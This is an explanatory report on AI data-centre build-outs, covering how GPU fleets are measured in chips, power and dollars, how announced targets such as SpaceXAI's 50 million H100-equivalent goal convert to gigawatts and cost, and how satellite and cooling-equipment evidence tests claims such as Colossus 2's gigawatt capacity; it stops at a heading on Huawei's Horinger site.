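# AI compute build-outs: what GPU fleets show about developers' ambitions, capability timelines, energy use and its ethics

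## What a compute build-out is and how it is measured

A compute build-out is the construction of data centres full of the chips that companies use to train and run AI systems. "Compute" means computing capacity. Most of the chips are GPUs (graphics processing units), which engineers first developed for drawing images and which suit AI because they carry out thousands of simple calculations at once. Google makes a comparable chip called the TPU and Amazon one called Trainium, and "GPU" here covers those too unless the difference matters. A developer's fleet is all the chips it can use, owned or rented, usually spread across several sites. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks these sites through satellite images, permits and company disclosures, counts a group of buildings as one data centre if they are close together (under 10 km, as a rule of thumb), share a hardware owner or an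 operator, and house AI chips.

The largest of these sites now need about as much electricity as a mid-sized American city. Companies tend to announce them years before they are finished, in whatever unit sounds best, so the same site can appear in the news measured in chips, gigawatts or dollars.

### What the chips are for

A frontier developer is a company that trains some of the most capable AI models. The usual examples are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's company, formerly xAI). Frontier developers use their chips for training, inference and research experiments.

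To train a model, software feeds it text, measures how badly it predicts what comes next, and adjusts billions of its internal numbers to reduce the error. This is repeated over a significant share of all the text on the internet. Researchers measure the work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, puts a recent frontier training run at around 10²⁶ FLOP. If everyone on Earth did one such operation every second, the run would take about 400 million years. One H100, the Nvidia chip commonly used as a reference, would need about 1,600 years at its rated top speed, but a hundred thousand of them can finish in weeks.

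GPUs working together must exchange results constantly, so builders pack them close together. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a standard Nvidia rack, a cabinet a little over two metres tall, holds 72 GPUs and draws more than 100 kilowatts, compared with about 10 for a rack in an ordinary data centre. Air alone cannot remove that much heat, so the buildings need liquid cooling and large machinery outside. They also need a lot of power in one place, and companies choose sites far more for access to that power than for nearness to users.

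Inference means running a finished model. A typical chatbot answer takes around 10¹⁴ calculations, a trillionth of the training run. ChatGPT had roughly a billion weekly users in June 2026. If each of them asked a thousand questions, the answers would use as much computation as the training run. AI agents use substantially more per task than a chatbot because they read longer inputs and work through many more steps.

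Research experiments get the least public attention. Before a final training run, a developer tests designs at smaller scale, abandons many of them, and trains some models it never releases. Ostrovsky reports Epoch's estimates that final training runs took less than a quarter of the research and development compute at OpenAI, and likewise at the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai.

A developer can move many of its chips from one use to another as its needs change, so the size of a fleet indicates how much computation is available in total but not how the developer divides it.

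### The units, and what each leaves out

The chip is the simplest unit and the most likely to mislead, because chips differ so much in speed. In October 2025 Amazon was running about 500,000 Trainium2 chips at New Carlisle, its site in Indiana, according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*. In the same month SpaceXAI brought the first 110,000 Nvidia GB200 processors online at Colossus 2 in Memphis, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. Amazon had more than four times as many chips, but the two sites' computing capacities were within a tenth of each other. The New York Times' *At Amazon's biggest data centre, everything is supersized for AI* explains that Amazon deliberately packs in twice as many simpler chips because it expects to get more computing power from the same electricity. Counts of a single manufacturer's chips can also differ by a factor of two, since Nvidia's GB200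 "superchip" contains two GPUs and an announcement may count either superchips or GPUs.

Analysts add up different kinds of chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match the fleet's combined peak speed. That speed is measured in FLOP per second, a rate that is easy to confuse with FLOP, an amount of work. Epoch AI's *Methodology* takes each chip's maximum speed in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision number format common in frontier training, and divides the total by the H100's 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. New Carlisle now has a peak of 1.62 × 10²¹ FLOP per second, or about 818,000 H100-equivalents. Nvidia's data sheet lists twice that speed for the H100 because Nvidia normally quotes performance with sparsity, a mode that skips some of the arithmetic and that most real work cannot use.

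An H100-equivalent is the best single unit for comparing fleets, but it leaves out memory and the speed of the links between chips. It is also based on peak speed, while a real training run achieves only a fraction of the peak, called utilisation. The unit suits training better than inference, which often uses still coarser number formats that can change how chips rank.

Megawatts measure how much electricity the hardware can draw. Power is harder to hide than chip counts, and it limits how much hardware a site can run, but it does not show how much computing the site gets from each watt. In October 2025 New Carlisle needed 398 MW for its 300,000 H100-equivalents, while Colossus 2 needed 239 MW for 278,000.

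Dollars are the least precise unit, mainly because announcements differ in what they include. Epoch estimates a capital cost of $38 billion per gigawatt of computing hardware, with $26 billion going to servers and networking and $12 billion to land, buildings and utility works. If one company quoted the full cost and another quoted only construction, the first figure would be more than three times the second for identical sites. Readers also can't tell from a capital cost when it will be paid, since a loan may run for many years after the site opens.

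### Power and energy, inside the server and at the fence

A gigawatt (1,000 MW) is a rate of energy use, like a car's speed, and a gigawatt-hour is an amount of energy, like the distance the car covers. A site drawing a constant 1 GW uses 1 GWh each hour, or 8,760 GWh over a year. Epoch finds that data centres average 60 to 80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance, so a 1 GW site uses between about 5,300 and 7,000 GWh a year.

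The difference between peak and average power matters because nearly every announcement compares the data centre with a city. Seattle uses about 9 million megawatt-hours a year, which over 8,760 hours is an average draw of about 1 GW. Its peak is higher, so comparing a data centre's maximum with the city's average makes the data centre look larger than it is. A fair comparison uses the same measure, peak or average, for both.

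Power figures can cover either the computing hardware or the whole facility. IT power is the electrical capacity that the servers and networking equipment need. Facility power adds cooling, lighting and electrical losses. The ratio of facility power to IT power is called power usage effectiveness (PUE). Where Epoch has no better evidence, it assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for giant cloud companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others.

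Power figures for the first cluster at Colossus 2 differ by up to 60%, though each is a valid measure of its size. SpaceX, which owns SpaceXAI, told investors that the cluster had "approximately 210 megawatts of compute power". Epoch takes this to mean the servers alone and puts the IT power at 239 MW. With a PUE of 1.4, the whole facility would need about 335 MW.

### Announced, contracted, under construction, operating

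A figure in any unit means little unless the reader knows what stage the project has reached. An announced fleet is a stated plan. The largest recent example is Colossus 3, a campus of up to 6 GW that SpaceX has proposed for Cochise County, Arizona. Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 3 Named for 6 GW Cochise County Data Center* (2026) reports that Musk gave it that name on 27 November, while the county was still drafting a reply to the state's attorney general about the project. A fleet is contracted once someone has signed binding agreements for chips, power or rented capacity. OpenAI and Anthropic get much of their compute through such agreements with companies such as Oracle and Amazon, and the terms for any particular site are often secret. Construction begins when land is cleared, and it is visible from orbit. A fleet is operating when its chips are installed, powered and doing work.

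One site can be in several stages at once. Builders cleared the first land at New Carlisle in February 2024. Epoch estimates that seven buildings were running in June 2025 with 398 MW of IT power, and that further buildings brought this to 626 MW in December, 910 MW in March 2026 and 1,037 MW in October. Fourteen more buildings should follow in March 2028, for a total of 1,925 MW. News coverage has used figures for the full plan from early on. Sherwood News, for example, described 30 buildings using up to 2.2 GW. If that figure is facility power, as it probably is, it agrees quite well with Epoch's projection, but it is roughly double what the site can draw today.

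Sometimes the gap concerns capacity that is said to be running already. In January 2026 Musk announced that Colossus 2 was operating at 1 GW, and Infobae's *El nuevo centro de datos de Elon Musk consume más energía* (2026) repeated the figure as fact. Epoch's timeline puts the site at 239 MW that month and 946 MW in June. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* also reports inconsistencies between company announcements and visible activity in its two case studies, the Colossus site in Memphis and a data centre in the United Arab Emirates.

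### The largest sites, and how fast the record moves

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), updated on 6 November, ranks operating sites by IT power. The compute column below uses Epoch AI's list of sites from about the same time.

| Site | Chip owner | Main users | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 | 818,000 |
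| Colossus 2, Memphis | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 946 | 1,112,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 | 1,019,000 |

New Carlisle ranks first of the three by power but last by compute. If Epoch's default PUE values hold for both sites, Colossus 2 would also overtake it on facility power, with about 1,320 MW against 1,240 MW. New Carlisle's lead in power is also smaller than the uncertainty in the estimates, which Epoch expects to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true values only 80% of the time. A later update to Epoch's list raised Colossus 2 to 1,246 MW and 1,475,000 H100-equivalents, which put it first on both measures.

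Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin is the largest on Epoch's list by planned size, at about 2,263 MW when it is complete in 2028. Epoch lists a planned site only if construction has started and the site has a significant chance of completion, so the 6 GW in Arizona does not appear. Epoch estimates that the list covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity in early December 2026, with a plausible range of 30 to 79%.

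The computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3-fold a year, since Colossus 1 launched in August 2024, according to an analysis that Epoch AI published in June 2026. Colossus 1 had 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024, and Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio had about 760,000 in May 2026, which is just under three doublings in just under 21 months. But the trend is based on a handful of record-holding sites whose sizes and dates are estimates. When Epoch randomly varied those estimates a thousand times, most of the resulting growth rates were between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year.

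The seven-month doubling time is for computing capacity, though people often repeat it as if it described electricity. *AI data centers*, by Epoch AI, notes that the record for power capacity has doubled more slowly, every ten months, because newer chips do more with each watt. Growth has also been uneven. In its June analysis, Epoch expected no site to be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, with a return to trend around the end of that year. The largest site need not be the largest training cluster, since an owner can split a site among customers or among many smaller jobs.

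People use figures like these to answer three questions. Forecasters want to know what a fleet of a given size could train, and how soon. Residents and electricity customers want to know how a build-out will affect them, and Ostrovsky's examples range from household bills to a spike in nitrogen dioxide near Colossus 1 after its gas turbines were installed. The third question is what the builders intend. Infobae thought Colossus 2 made it clear that Musk's strategy rests on the idea that whoever has the most compute will have the advantage in the next wave of models. But five months later Anthropic, a direct competitor, was due to start using the site.

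## Converting an announced figure into chips, power and money

In July 2025 Elon Musk set xAI (now SpaceXAI) a goal of 50 million H100-equivalents "online within 5 years". He repeated it in August, according to *Elon Musk doubles down on goal of 50 million H100-equivalent GPUs* (Tom's Hardware). In September 2026 *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* (Tom's Hardware) still gave it as his aim for 2030. The goal is for computing capacity, so the company could reach it with far fewer than 50 million physical chips. "Online" means running at the same time, so retired chips don't count.

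### Computing speed

One H100 performs about 10¹⁵ floating-point operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. Fifty million of them would perform about 5 × 10²², so the goal comes to about 50,000 exaFLOPS (one exaFLOPS is 10¹⁸ floating-point operations per second).

Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says xAI is targeting 50 million 'H100 equivalent' AI GPUs* gave the GPUs' combined speed as "50 ExaFLOPS", a thousandth of the correct total, and TechRadar's *Elon Musk says xAI will have 50 million 'H100 equivalent' Nvidia GPUs* repeated the error. Readers could have caught it from the articles alone, because 50 exaFLOPS is the speed of only 50,000 H100s and both articles said xAI was already running 200,000 H100s and H200s. The first article's estimates of power and chip numbers are unaffected because they are based on the 50 million figure, not the incorrect total.

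The same error appeared a year later. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk says xAI will increase data center capacity 7x by 2027* estimated that SpaceX's planned expansion would hold at least 29,083 racks of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, which together would deliver at least 105 exaFLOPS for inference. A single rack delivers 3.6 exaFLOPS, according to R&D World's *Nvidia unveils Vera Rubin architecture at CES* (2026), so 29,083 racks would deliver about 105,000 exaFLOPS, roughly 1,000 times the 105 given.

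The total also depends on the number format. Epoch AI's H100-equivalent uses 8-bit arithmetic, in which an H100 is about twice as fast as in 16-bit, so the 50 million goal becomes 99,000 exaFLOPS. Nvidia's 3.6 exaFLOPS for the Vera Rubin rack is a 4-bit figure, so comparing it with either the 16-bit or the 8-bit total would overstate the newer chip's advantage.

### Power

The press figure for power was 35 GW, which is 50 million times the 700 watts that one H100 draws. It covers the chips alone and leaves out the rest of the server, the other computing equipment in the building, and the cooling. Epoch AI uses two formulas to include them:

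IT power = number of GPUs × server power per GPU × 1.14

Facility power = IT power × PUE

The 1.14 multiplier covers computing equipment outside the AI servers. At Colossus 2, SpaceX's 210 MW for the first 110,000 GPUs works out to 1.9 kW of server power per GPU. Multiplying the 210 MW by 1.14 gives Epoch's figure of 239 MW of IT power.

The simplest way to estimate the power needed for the 50 million goal is to use the power per H100-equivalent at a site the company already runs. Epoch's November figures for Colossus 2 are 946 MW and about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, or roughly 0.85 kW each. At that rate, 50 million would need about 43 GW of IT power, or 60 GW for the whole facility at a PUE of 1.4.

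Other fleets have different ratios. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI at 1.9 GW and 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 1.1 kW per H100-equivalent. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) gives a little over 10 GW for 15 million worldwide, or about 0.7 kW each. At those ratios, Musk's goal would require 33 to 56 GW. The fleets have different chips, and the power figures probably don't all include the same equipment.

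More efficient chips would lower the total considerably. Colossus 2 uses GPUs from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, and Musk plans to build only on its successor, Vera Rubin, according to Fortune's *Elon Musk says SpaceX data centers will crush competitors* (2026). The brokerage Bernstein estimates that a 1 GW data centre could hold 3,557 Vera Rubin racks, as reported in 許's *建1GW AI資料中心要470億美元！伯恩斯坦揭露輝達Vera Rubin天價建置成本*. Bernstein puts the performance of each rack at 2,520 petaFLOPS in 8-bit arithmetic, compared with 720 for a Blackwell rack (a petaFLOPS is 10¹⁵ FLOP per second).

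Bernstein's rack speeds need halving before conversion because they are almost certainly Nvidia's ratings with sparsity. Epoch's count of GPUs and H100-equivalents at Colossus 2 implies that a Blackwell rack delivers only about 360 petaFLOPS. At half the quoted speed, a Vera Rubin rack equals about 640 H100s. The goal would then take about 78,500 racks, or 5.7 million GPUs, and 22 GW of facility power, compared with 11 GW at the full quoted speed.

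Tom's Hardware's lowest estimate was 4.7 GW, which assumed Nvidia's later Feynman chips and another doubling of performance per watt. It called this speculation.

Companies' own power figures also need checking. SpaceX reported 1.4 GW of "nameplate" capacity in mid-2026. Tom's Hardware treated this as facility power, subtracted cooling and other overheads, and concluded that only 0.8 to 0.95 GW reached the AI chips. But according to Heffernan's *SpaceX*, the company calculates nameplate draw by multiplying the number of GPUs it has installed by the power draw of each. If so, the 1.4 GW did not include cooling, and subtracting it makes the fleet look too small.

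### Cost per gigawatt

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in October 2026 that each gigawatt of data centre costs $50 billion, according to Asianet Newsable. His figure includes land, buildings, power and cooling as well as the computing equipment. Musk's goal of 43 GW would cost about $2.1 trillion at that rate. Huang's figure is best read as a high estimate, because he sells the most expensive part of a data centre and was launching a product meant to cut delays, which seem more serious when a site costs more.

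Bernstein published another cost estimate in late 2025, which Investing.com reported in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), and two more in June 2026, which Exame reported in *Novo sistema de IA da Nvidia terá custo recorde por rack* (2026). Exame's *Chips, refrigeração e energia* (2026) describes Bloomberg's cost estimate for a hypothetical site near Abilene, Texas.

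| Estimate | Hardware or site | Billion dollars per GW |
|---|---|---|
| Bernstein, November 2025 | Blackwell | 35 |
| Bernstein, June 2026 | Blackwell | 40.5 |
| Bernstein, June 2026 | Vera Rubin | 47 |
| Bloomberg, October 2026 | Hypothetical Texas site | 30 |
| Epoch AI | Any, per GW of IT power | 38 |
| Epoch AI | Any, per GW of facility power | 30 |
| Huang, October 2026 | Not specified | 50 |

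Much of the disagreement is about hardware. Bloomberg estimates $17.1 billion for chips and servers, while Bernstein estimates about $32 billion for Vera Rubin racks, partly because it expects the price of high-speed memory to more than triple. A gigawatt of Vera Rubin costs more than a gigawatt of Blackwell but does much more computing. The 22 GW version of Musk's goal would cost about $1 trillion at Bernstein's rate, and the 43 GW version would cost $1.6 trillion at Epoch's rate for IT power.

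Cost estimates for particular sites may add no new evidence. BGR's *How Much Does It Cost To Build A Data Center?* cites Epoch's estimate of $35.8 billion for Colossus 2, which is almost exactly the site's 946 MW multiplied by Epoch's standard $38 billion per gigawatt.

Other figures exclude the chips. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* reports that an early draft of the filing gave a cost of $2.7 million per megawatt for the first two clusters at Colossus 2. That is $2.7 billion per gigawatt, about a tenth of Epoch's estimate for servers and networking alone.

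These are all costs of building and equipping a site. Epoch AI also estimates that owning and running 1 GW of IT capacity costs $8.5 billion a year, with the capital cost spread over the equipment's life. For 43 GW, that is about $360 billion a year. The yearly cost per gigawatt would be about $13 billion if the servers lasted three years and $7 billion if they lasted seven.

### Whether the target is plausible

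Epoch AI counts 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide through 2025. Musk's goal would give one company about two and a half times that computing capacity.

The target of 50 million H100-equivalents is less startling as a growth rate. The two Colossus sites had about 1.4 million between them in mid-2026, so reaching 50 million by mid-2030 means growing 36-fold in four years, or doubling about every nine months. The record for the largest single site has grown faster, doubling every seven months, and Epoch estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity quadrupled in 2025.

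I would put the difficulty in the last doubling.

 It would add 25 million H100-equivalents in nine months, more than chip makers had sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

The cost raises a similar problem. Spread evenly over four years, $1 trillion to $2.1 trillion is $250 billion to $530 billion a year. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent $413 billion on capital investments in 2025, according to Quartz (2026). SpaceX's AI segment had an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $2.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026, as The Decoder's *SpaceX's ambitious compute goals could require over two million Nvidia Rubin GPUs* reports. To pay for the build-out, SpaceX would need enormous outside funding or much faster revenue growth.

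Musk has since set goals in gigawatts that sound smaller but are harder to meet. IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* reports that in October 2026 he said SpaceX aimed to add 20 GW during 2027, which he called difficult but possible. The company had reported 1.7 GW at the end of September. On Bernstein's figures, with the speeds halved, a gigawatt of Vera Rubin chips provides about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, so 20 GW would add about 45 million and bring SpaceX close to its 2030 goal more than two years early.

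### Common errors

People often mistake a site's final capacity for its present capacity. Epoch AI lists 1,632 MW as the projected capacity of Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana in 2028, and its June forecast had no computing capacity running there on 1 December 2026. Heffernan credits the same number to Epoch's database but describes it as "live". Quartz gives two more future figures for Hyperion, a design capacity of 5 GW and a first phase of 2 GW by 2030.

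Double counting is harder to spot, because every figure in the sum may be correct. The Decoder lists OpenAI's announced capacity as 6 GW with AMD, at least 10 GW with Nvidia and around 2 GW with Amazon. OpenAI's Stargate programme with Oracle and SoftBank has a 10 GW target. These figures add up to about 28 GW, but that total very likely counts some capacity twice, because the AMD and Nvidia deals are for chips, Stargate is for sites, and the chips have to be installed at some site.

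Rented capacity can also be counted twice. SpaceX includes the capacity it rents to Anthropic in its own total, and Anthropic can fairly include it in the compute it uses. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* keeps use separate from ownership for this reason, and a total should count only one or the other. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion, and adding that to what SpaceX spends on the same data centres would likewise count much of the investment twice.

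A raw GPU count can understate a fleet's computing power when it mixes chip generations. In September 2026 Tom's Hardware totalled SpaceXAI's GPUs at 1.44 million, including 660,000 that were not yet running. About 200,000 were H100s and H200s, and the other 1.24 million were Blackwell chips, each worth about 2.5 H100s in 8-bit arithmetic. The whole fleet would come to about 3.3 million H100-equivalents.

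GPU counts can be wrong even within one chip generation. In July 2025, Tom's Hardware reported that Colossus 2 would have over a million GPUs because it took Musk's figure of 550,000 GB200s and GB300s to mean pairs of GPUs. Musk's own count for the site in September 2026 was 550,000 GPUs. Huang once claimed that Nvidia had shipped 6 million Blackwell GPUs, but he was counting the two pieces of silicon in each package separately. Epoch AI counts each package as one GPU, which gives 3 million.

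Spending totals are hard to interpret without an end date. Two trillion dollars is $500 billion a year over four years but $200 billion a year over ten, and a longer period also includes more spending on replacing worn-out chips. In November 2026 SpaceX announced more than $74 billion for two campuses, about $24 billion for Starbase in Texas and $50 billion for Cochise County in Arizona. IBTimes UK's *'Probably Reaches 8 to 10GW'* reports that SpaceX's filing for Starbase proposed 4.3 GW of generating capacity, and that Musk later raised his estimate to between 8 and 10 GW without giving a new timetable.

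Dividing an announced total by the planned power is a quick way to test it. Starbase's $24 billion for 4.3 GW is about $5.6 billion per gigawatt, less than half of what Epoch allows for land, buildings and utility works. The $24 billion can't cover a full set of chips, so it is either a first instalment or the cost of something much smaller than the finished campus.

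## Checking whether the fleet exists

Dividing an announcement's dollars by its gigawatts can expose implausible figures, but it can't show whether anyone has installed any chips. Outsiders have to infer that from documents and photographs, which are each incomplete.

| Evidence, weakest first | What it can establish | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Executive's statement | What the company wants people to expect | Often the unit, and whether the figure is present or planned |
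| Supply or rental contract | That someone has committed money | Whether the equipment arrives and stays in use |
| Permit | Planned buildings, generators and power | Whether the plan still holds, and usually the chips |
| Satellite image | What stands on the site, and since when | What is inside the buildings |
| Thermal image | That a building is giving off heat | What work the machines are doing, and for whom |
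| Confirmed chip count | Computing capacity and the power it needs | How hard the chips work, and for whom |

Specific statements are more useful because other people can check them. Heffernan reports that in September 2026 Musk listed the chips at Colossus 2 by model, with 110,000 GB200s and 440,000 GB300s. He also promised 220,000 more the following week, 220,000 in November and, "if we get lucky", another 220,000 by late December. More than half of the chips he listed were therefore only forecast. The same figures would deserve more weight in a securities filing, because a company can face legal action for misleading investors.

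Contracts show commitment, but delivery can lag far behind. In 2025 the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis reported in *xAI's Colossus 2 first gigawatt datacenter* that xAI had 1,140 MW of gas turbines on order from one supplier, but only about 460 MW running or under construction. Contracts can also end early. Google agreed to rent about 110,000 GPUs from SpaceX until June 2029, but either side can withdraw on 90 days' notice after the initial ramp-up.

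Most data centres need an air-quality permit because their diesel backup generators pollute. The permit lists the number and size of the generators. Builders often size them to carry the whole site, so their total capacity is a rough estimate of the site's peak power. Epoch AI warns that backup capacity is sometimes much lower than peak power, increasingly so at the largest sites. A permit for a main power plant shows even less about the computing. The one regulators granted for Colossus 2 in March 2026 covers 41 turbines with 1.2 GW of capacity, according to xAI, but that doesn't show how many chips the company has bought.

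Builders don't always wait for permits, either. ServerNews' *Spam и Gun Range* reports that in October Mississippi's environmental regulator accused a SpaceXAI subsidiary of starting earthworks and construction before a required stormwater permit covered the work.

Satellite images help because the company doesn't control them. Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites are too coarse to count machines but frequent enough to date land clearing and new roofs. Commercial images at 30 cm per pixel or better can show individual fans. The Federation of American Scientists suggests using such images to help monitor future international agreements on AI. Its study uses some data collected for Epoch's project, so it is not fully independent of that project.

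Heat is better evidence than a finished roof that the computers underneath are on. SynMax, which sells monitoring of industrial sites, flew thermal drones over Stargate Abilene and reported in *Vulcan Weekly Research* that the first two units were running while work continued on the third and fourth.

Chip counts rank highest because multiplying them by per-chip figures gives both computing capacity and power. But the count usually comes from the company. It is most convincing when the company gives it to investors and the cooling equipment outside is large enough for that many chips.

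### Estimating power from cooling equipment

Epoch AI combines most of these kinds of evidence, and many press reports on the size of AI data centres rely on its estimates. Its researchers start from news, company announcements, social media and other databases. When they have only a rough location, they search satellite images by eye. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they found a large patch of newly cleared land there and recognised the buildings because they resembled those at Amazon's site in Indiana.

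A data centre can look like a warehouse from above. Epoch tells them apart by looking for a combination of cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation.

The next step is to estimate power from the cooling equipment, which has to be large enough to remove the heat that nearly all the chips' electricity turns into. Epoch fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model predicts how much heat a unit can remove, based on its type, its floor area, and the number and diameter of its fans. At Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, one building has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, and the model predicts a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

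The cooling equipment also removes heat from lighting and power supplies, so Epoch divides by an allowance for these, which it calls cooling overhead:

IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Multiplying by PUE then gives facility power. Epoch uses PUE at full capacity, which tends to be slightly higher than the yearly average companies publish because cooling uses the most power on hot days.

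If Epoch knows the number and type of chips, it calculates IT power from those instead, and it trusts this result more. Usually it doesn't know, so it estimates the chips from the power, assuming that a building contains whatever its owner was buying about one quarter before the building opened. Any error in the power estimate therefore carries over into the estimate of computing capacity, so the second can't be used to check the first.

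Epoch AI expects 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If so, an estimate of 500 MW has a likely range of 357 to 700 MW, and one site in five should fall outside its range. Going by product specifications, the cooling model could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. Where Epoch had another figure for comparison, the model's estimate was between 77% and 118% of it. However, Epoch adjusted the model using the same reference data, so this agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than a test on independent data would be.

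The larger mistakes come from misidentifying equipment. Epoch first mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for evaporative towers, which look similar from above but remove much more heat. This led to an estimate of 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The method also fails for Amazon's standard data centres, which can hold tens of thousands of Trainium chips with no obvious fans outside.

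Several rough sources can compensate for one another. Epoch had six estimates of facility power at Stargate Abilene, some from reported figures and others from its own cooling and chip models. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch settled on 147 MW.

Epoch's database is also incomplete, covering an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity. Sites under 100 MW are the easiest to miss, and most of the listed sites are in the United States. A fleet's absence from the database is therefore weak evidence that it doesn't exist, particularly if the fleet is outside the country or spread over many small buildings.

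### The gigawatt claim for Colossus 2

In January 2026 Musk called Colossus 2 the world's first gigawatt training cluster. Epoch's researchers responded with a satellite image and estimated that the site had only about 350 MW of cooling, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*.

Musk didn't say whether he meant IT power or facility power, so the fair test uses facility power, which favours him. In Epoch's model, a site with a PUE of 1.4 has facility power of at most 1.4 times its cooling capacity, which here is 490 MW. If the coolers could remove twice as much heat as the model predicted, the limit would be 980 MW, still short of a gigawatt.

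The chip count supports the same conclusion. An image from 13 January 2026 showed more coolers, batteries and turbines being installed, but until April, Epoch AI counts only the first cluster of 110,000 GPUs as running. The table applies the factor of 1.4 to Epoch AI's estimate at each date, and the last row comes from its updated list.

| Date in 2026 | IT power (MW) | Likely range (MW) |
|---|---|---|
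| 13 January | 239 | 171–335 |
| 6 April | 490 | 350–686 |
| 15 June | 946 | 676–1,324 |
| Late November | 1,246 | 890–1,744 |

The January estimate would have to be too low by a factor of four for the site to have had a gigawatt of IT power, or by a factor of three for a gigawatt of facility power. Either error would be far larger than any Epoch has reported for its method, so Musk's claim was almost certainly false when he made it.

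The figure did have a basis, though, which 3DTested describes as 550,000 Blackwell GPUs. SpaceX's second cluster has 110,000 GPUs and 220 MW of server power, or 2 kW per GPU. At that rate, 550,000 GPUs need 1.1 GW for the servers and about 1.25 GW of IT power in total. Musk seems to have described the planned fleet as if it were already running, when the site had about a fifth of that many GPUs.

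The date when the site passed a gigawatt is harder to establish. Epoch's June estimate starts from SpaceX's description of its next expansion, which implied at least 830 MW of server power in total. Epoch accepted that the expansion had happened because the visible cooling could support about 850 MW of IT power and the turbines about 900 MW. The estimate's likely range is 676 to 1,324 MW, so the site may or may not have had a gigawatt of IT power by then. Facility power, at about 1,320 MW, had probably passed a gigawatt.

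Whether Colossus 2 was the first site to reach a gigawatt depends on how power is measured. In January, New Carlisle was the larger site, with 470,000 H100-equivalents to Colossus 2's 280,000, according to Epoch AI. If Epoch's default PUE values hold, New Carlisle reached a gigawatt of facility power in March, with about 1,090 MW, while Colossus 2 had under 700 MW in early April. For IT power, the order is unclear. New Carlisle had 1,037 MW in October, and Colossus 2 could have reached a gigawatt at any time between June and late November, because Epoch updates a site only when new images or documents arrive.

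The evidence also leaves open whether Colossus 2 was a single "training cluster". Satellite images can't show which GPUs are working together, and by July the AI company Reflection AI was renting part of the site.

SpaceX's own accounts partly support the later estimates. The company reported 1.4 GW across its sites on 30 June. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) gives 340 MW of IT power for the older site. With the 946 MW at Colossus 2, the total is 1,286 MW, within 10% of the company's figure. The two totals are only partly independent, since Epoch used SpaceX's chip counts. Press coverage adds less evidence than it seems to, because the 350 MW estimate that ServerNews was still comparing with Musk's claim in November is the same satellite reading that 3DTested reported in January.

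Musk's September schedule implied 770,000 GPUs at Colossus 2 by early October and 990,000 by the end of November. Epoch's late-November figure of 1.475 million H100-equivalents corresponds to about 590,000 Blackwell GPUs, at 2.5 H100-equivalents each. The gap could mean that either the chips or Epoch's update was late, and newer images should show which.

### Requests and projects that may never become buildings

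Colossus 2 had a building that could be photographed, but much of the capacity in forecasts of electricity demand exists only as requests to connect to the grid. A request costs little compared with a data centre, so a developer that hasn't chosen a site can ask several utilities for power and build in only one of their territories. If it wants 1 GW and asks four utilities, their forecasts may together include 4 GW of new demand. Outsiders often can't remove the duplicates, because the applications may be confidential or filed under different company names.

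Even at a real site, the power requested can differ from the power supplied. A May 2025 document from Memphis's utility, cited by Cleanview, showed xAI receiving 150 MW from the grid at Colossus 1 and requesting another 150 MW. Counting the request as supply would have doubled the site's apparent grid power. But grid connections can understate the total power of a site that generates some of its own electricity. Epoch later estimated 340 MW for Colossus 1's computing hardware alone, more than the 300 MW supplied and requested combined.

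A data-centre project that plans to generate its own power onsite avoids the queue for a grid connection, but it may never be built. The International Energy Agency found that only about one-fifth of US data-centre projects with plans for onsite gas power had begun clearing land or construction. The rest may still go ahead, but for now they should be counted only as announced.

Construction is much better evidence, but it isn't conclusive. OpenAI's Stargate programme had seven US sites in spring 2026, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate where the US sites stand* concluded that building had begun widely enough for the full project to finish by 2029. Yet in data Epoch AI published that June, only the Abilene site had any computing capacity installed. Lordstown, Ohio, home to another site, had banned future data centres, and the Michigan site faced local opposition.

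The developer using a site can also change during construction. OpenAI pulled out of an expansion at Abilene, and Epoch now lists an expansion there with Microsoft as both owner and user of the chips. Epoch projects about 740,000 H100-equivalents for September 2027. Satellite images would have shown steady construction throughout, but not the change of developer, so anyone counting the buildings towards OpenAI's fleet would have had the wrong owner.

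### Huawei's Horinger site

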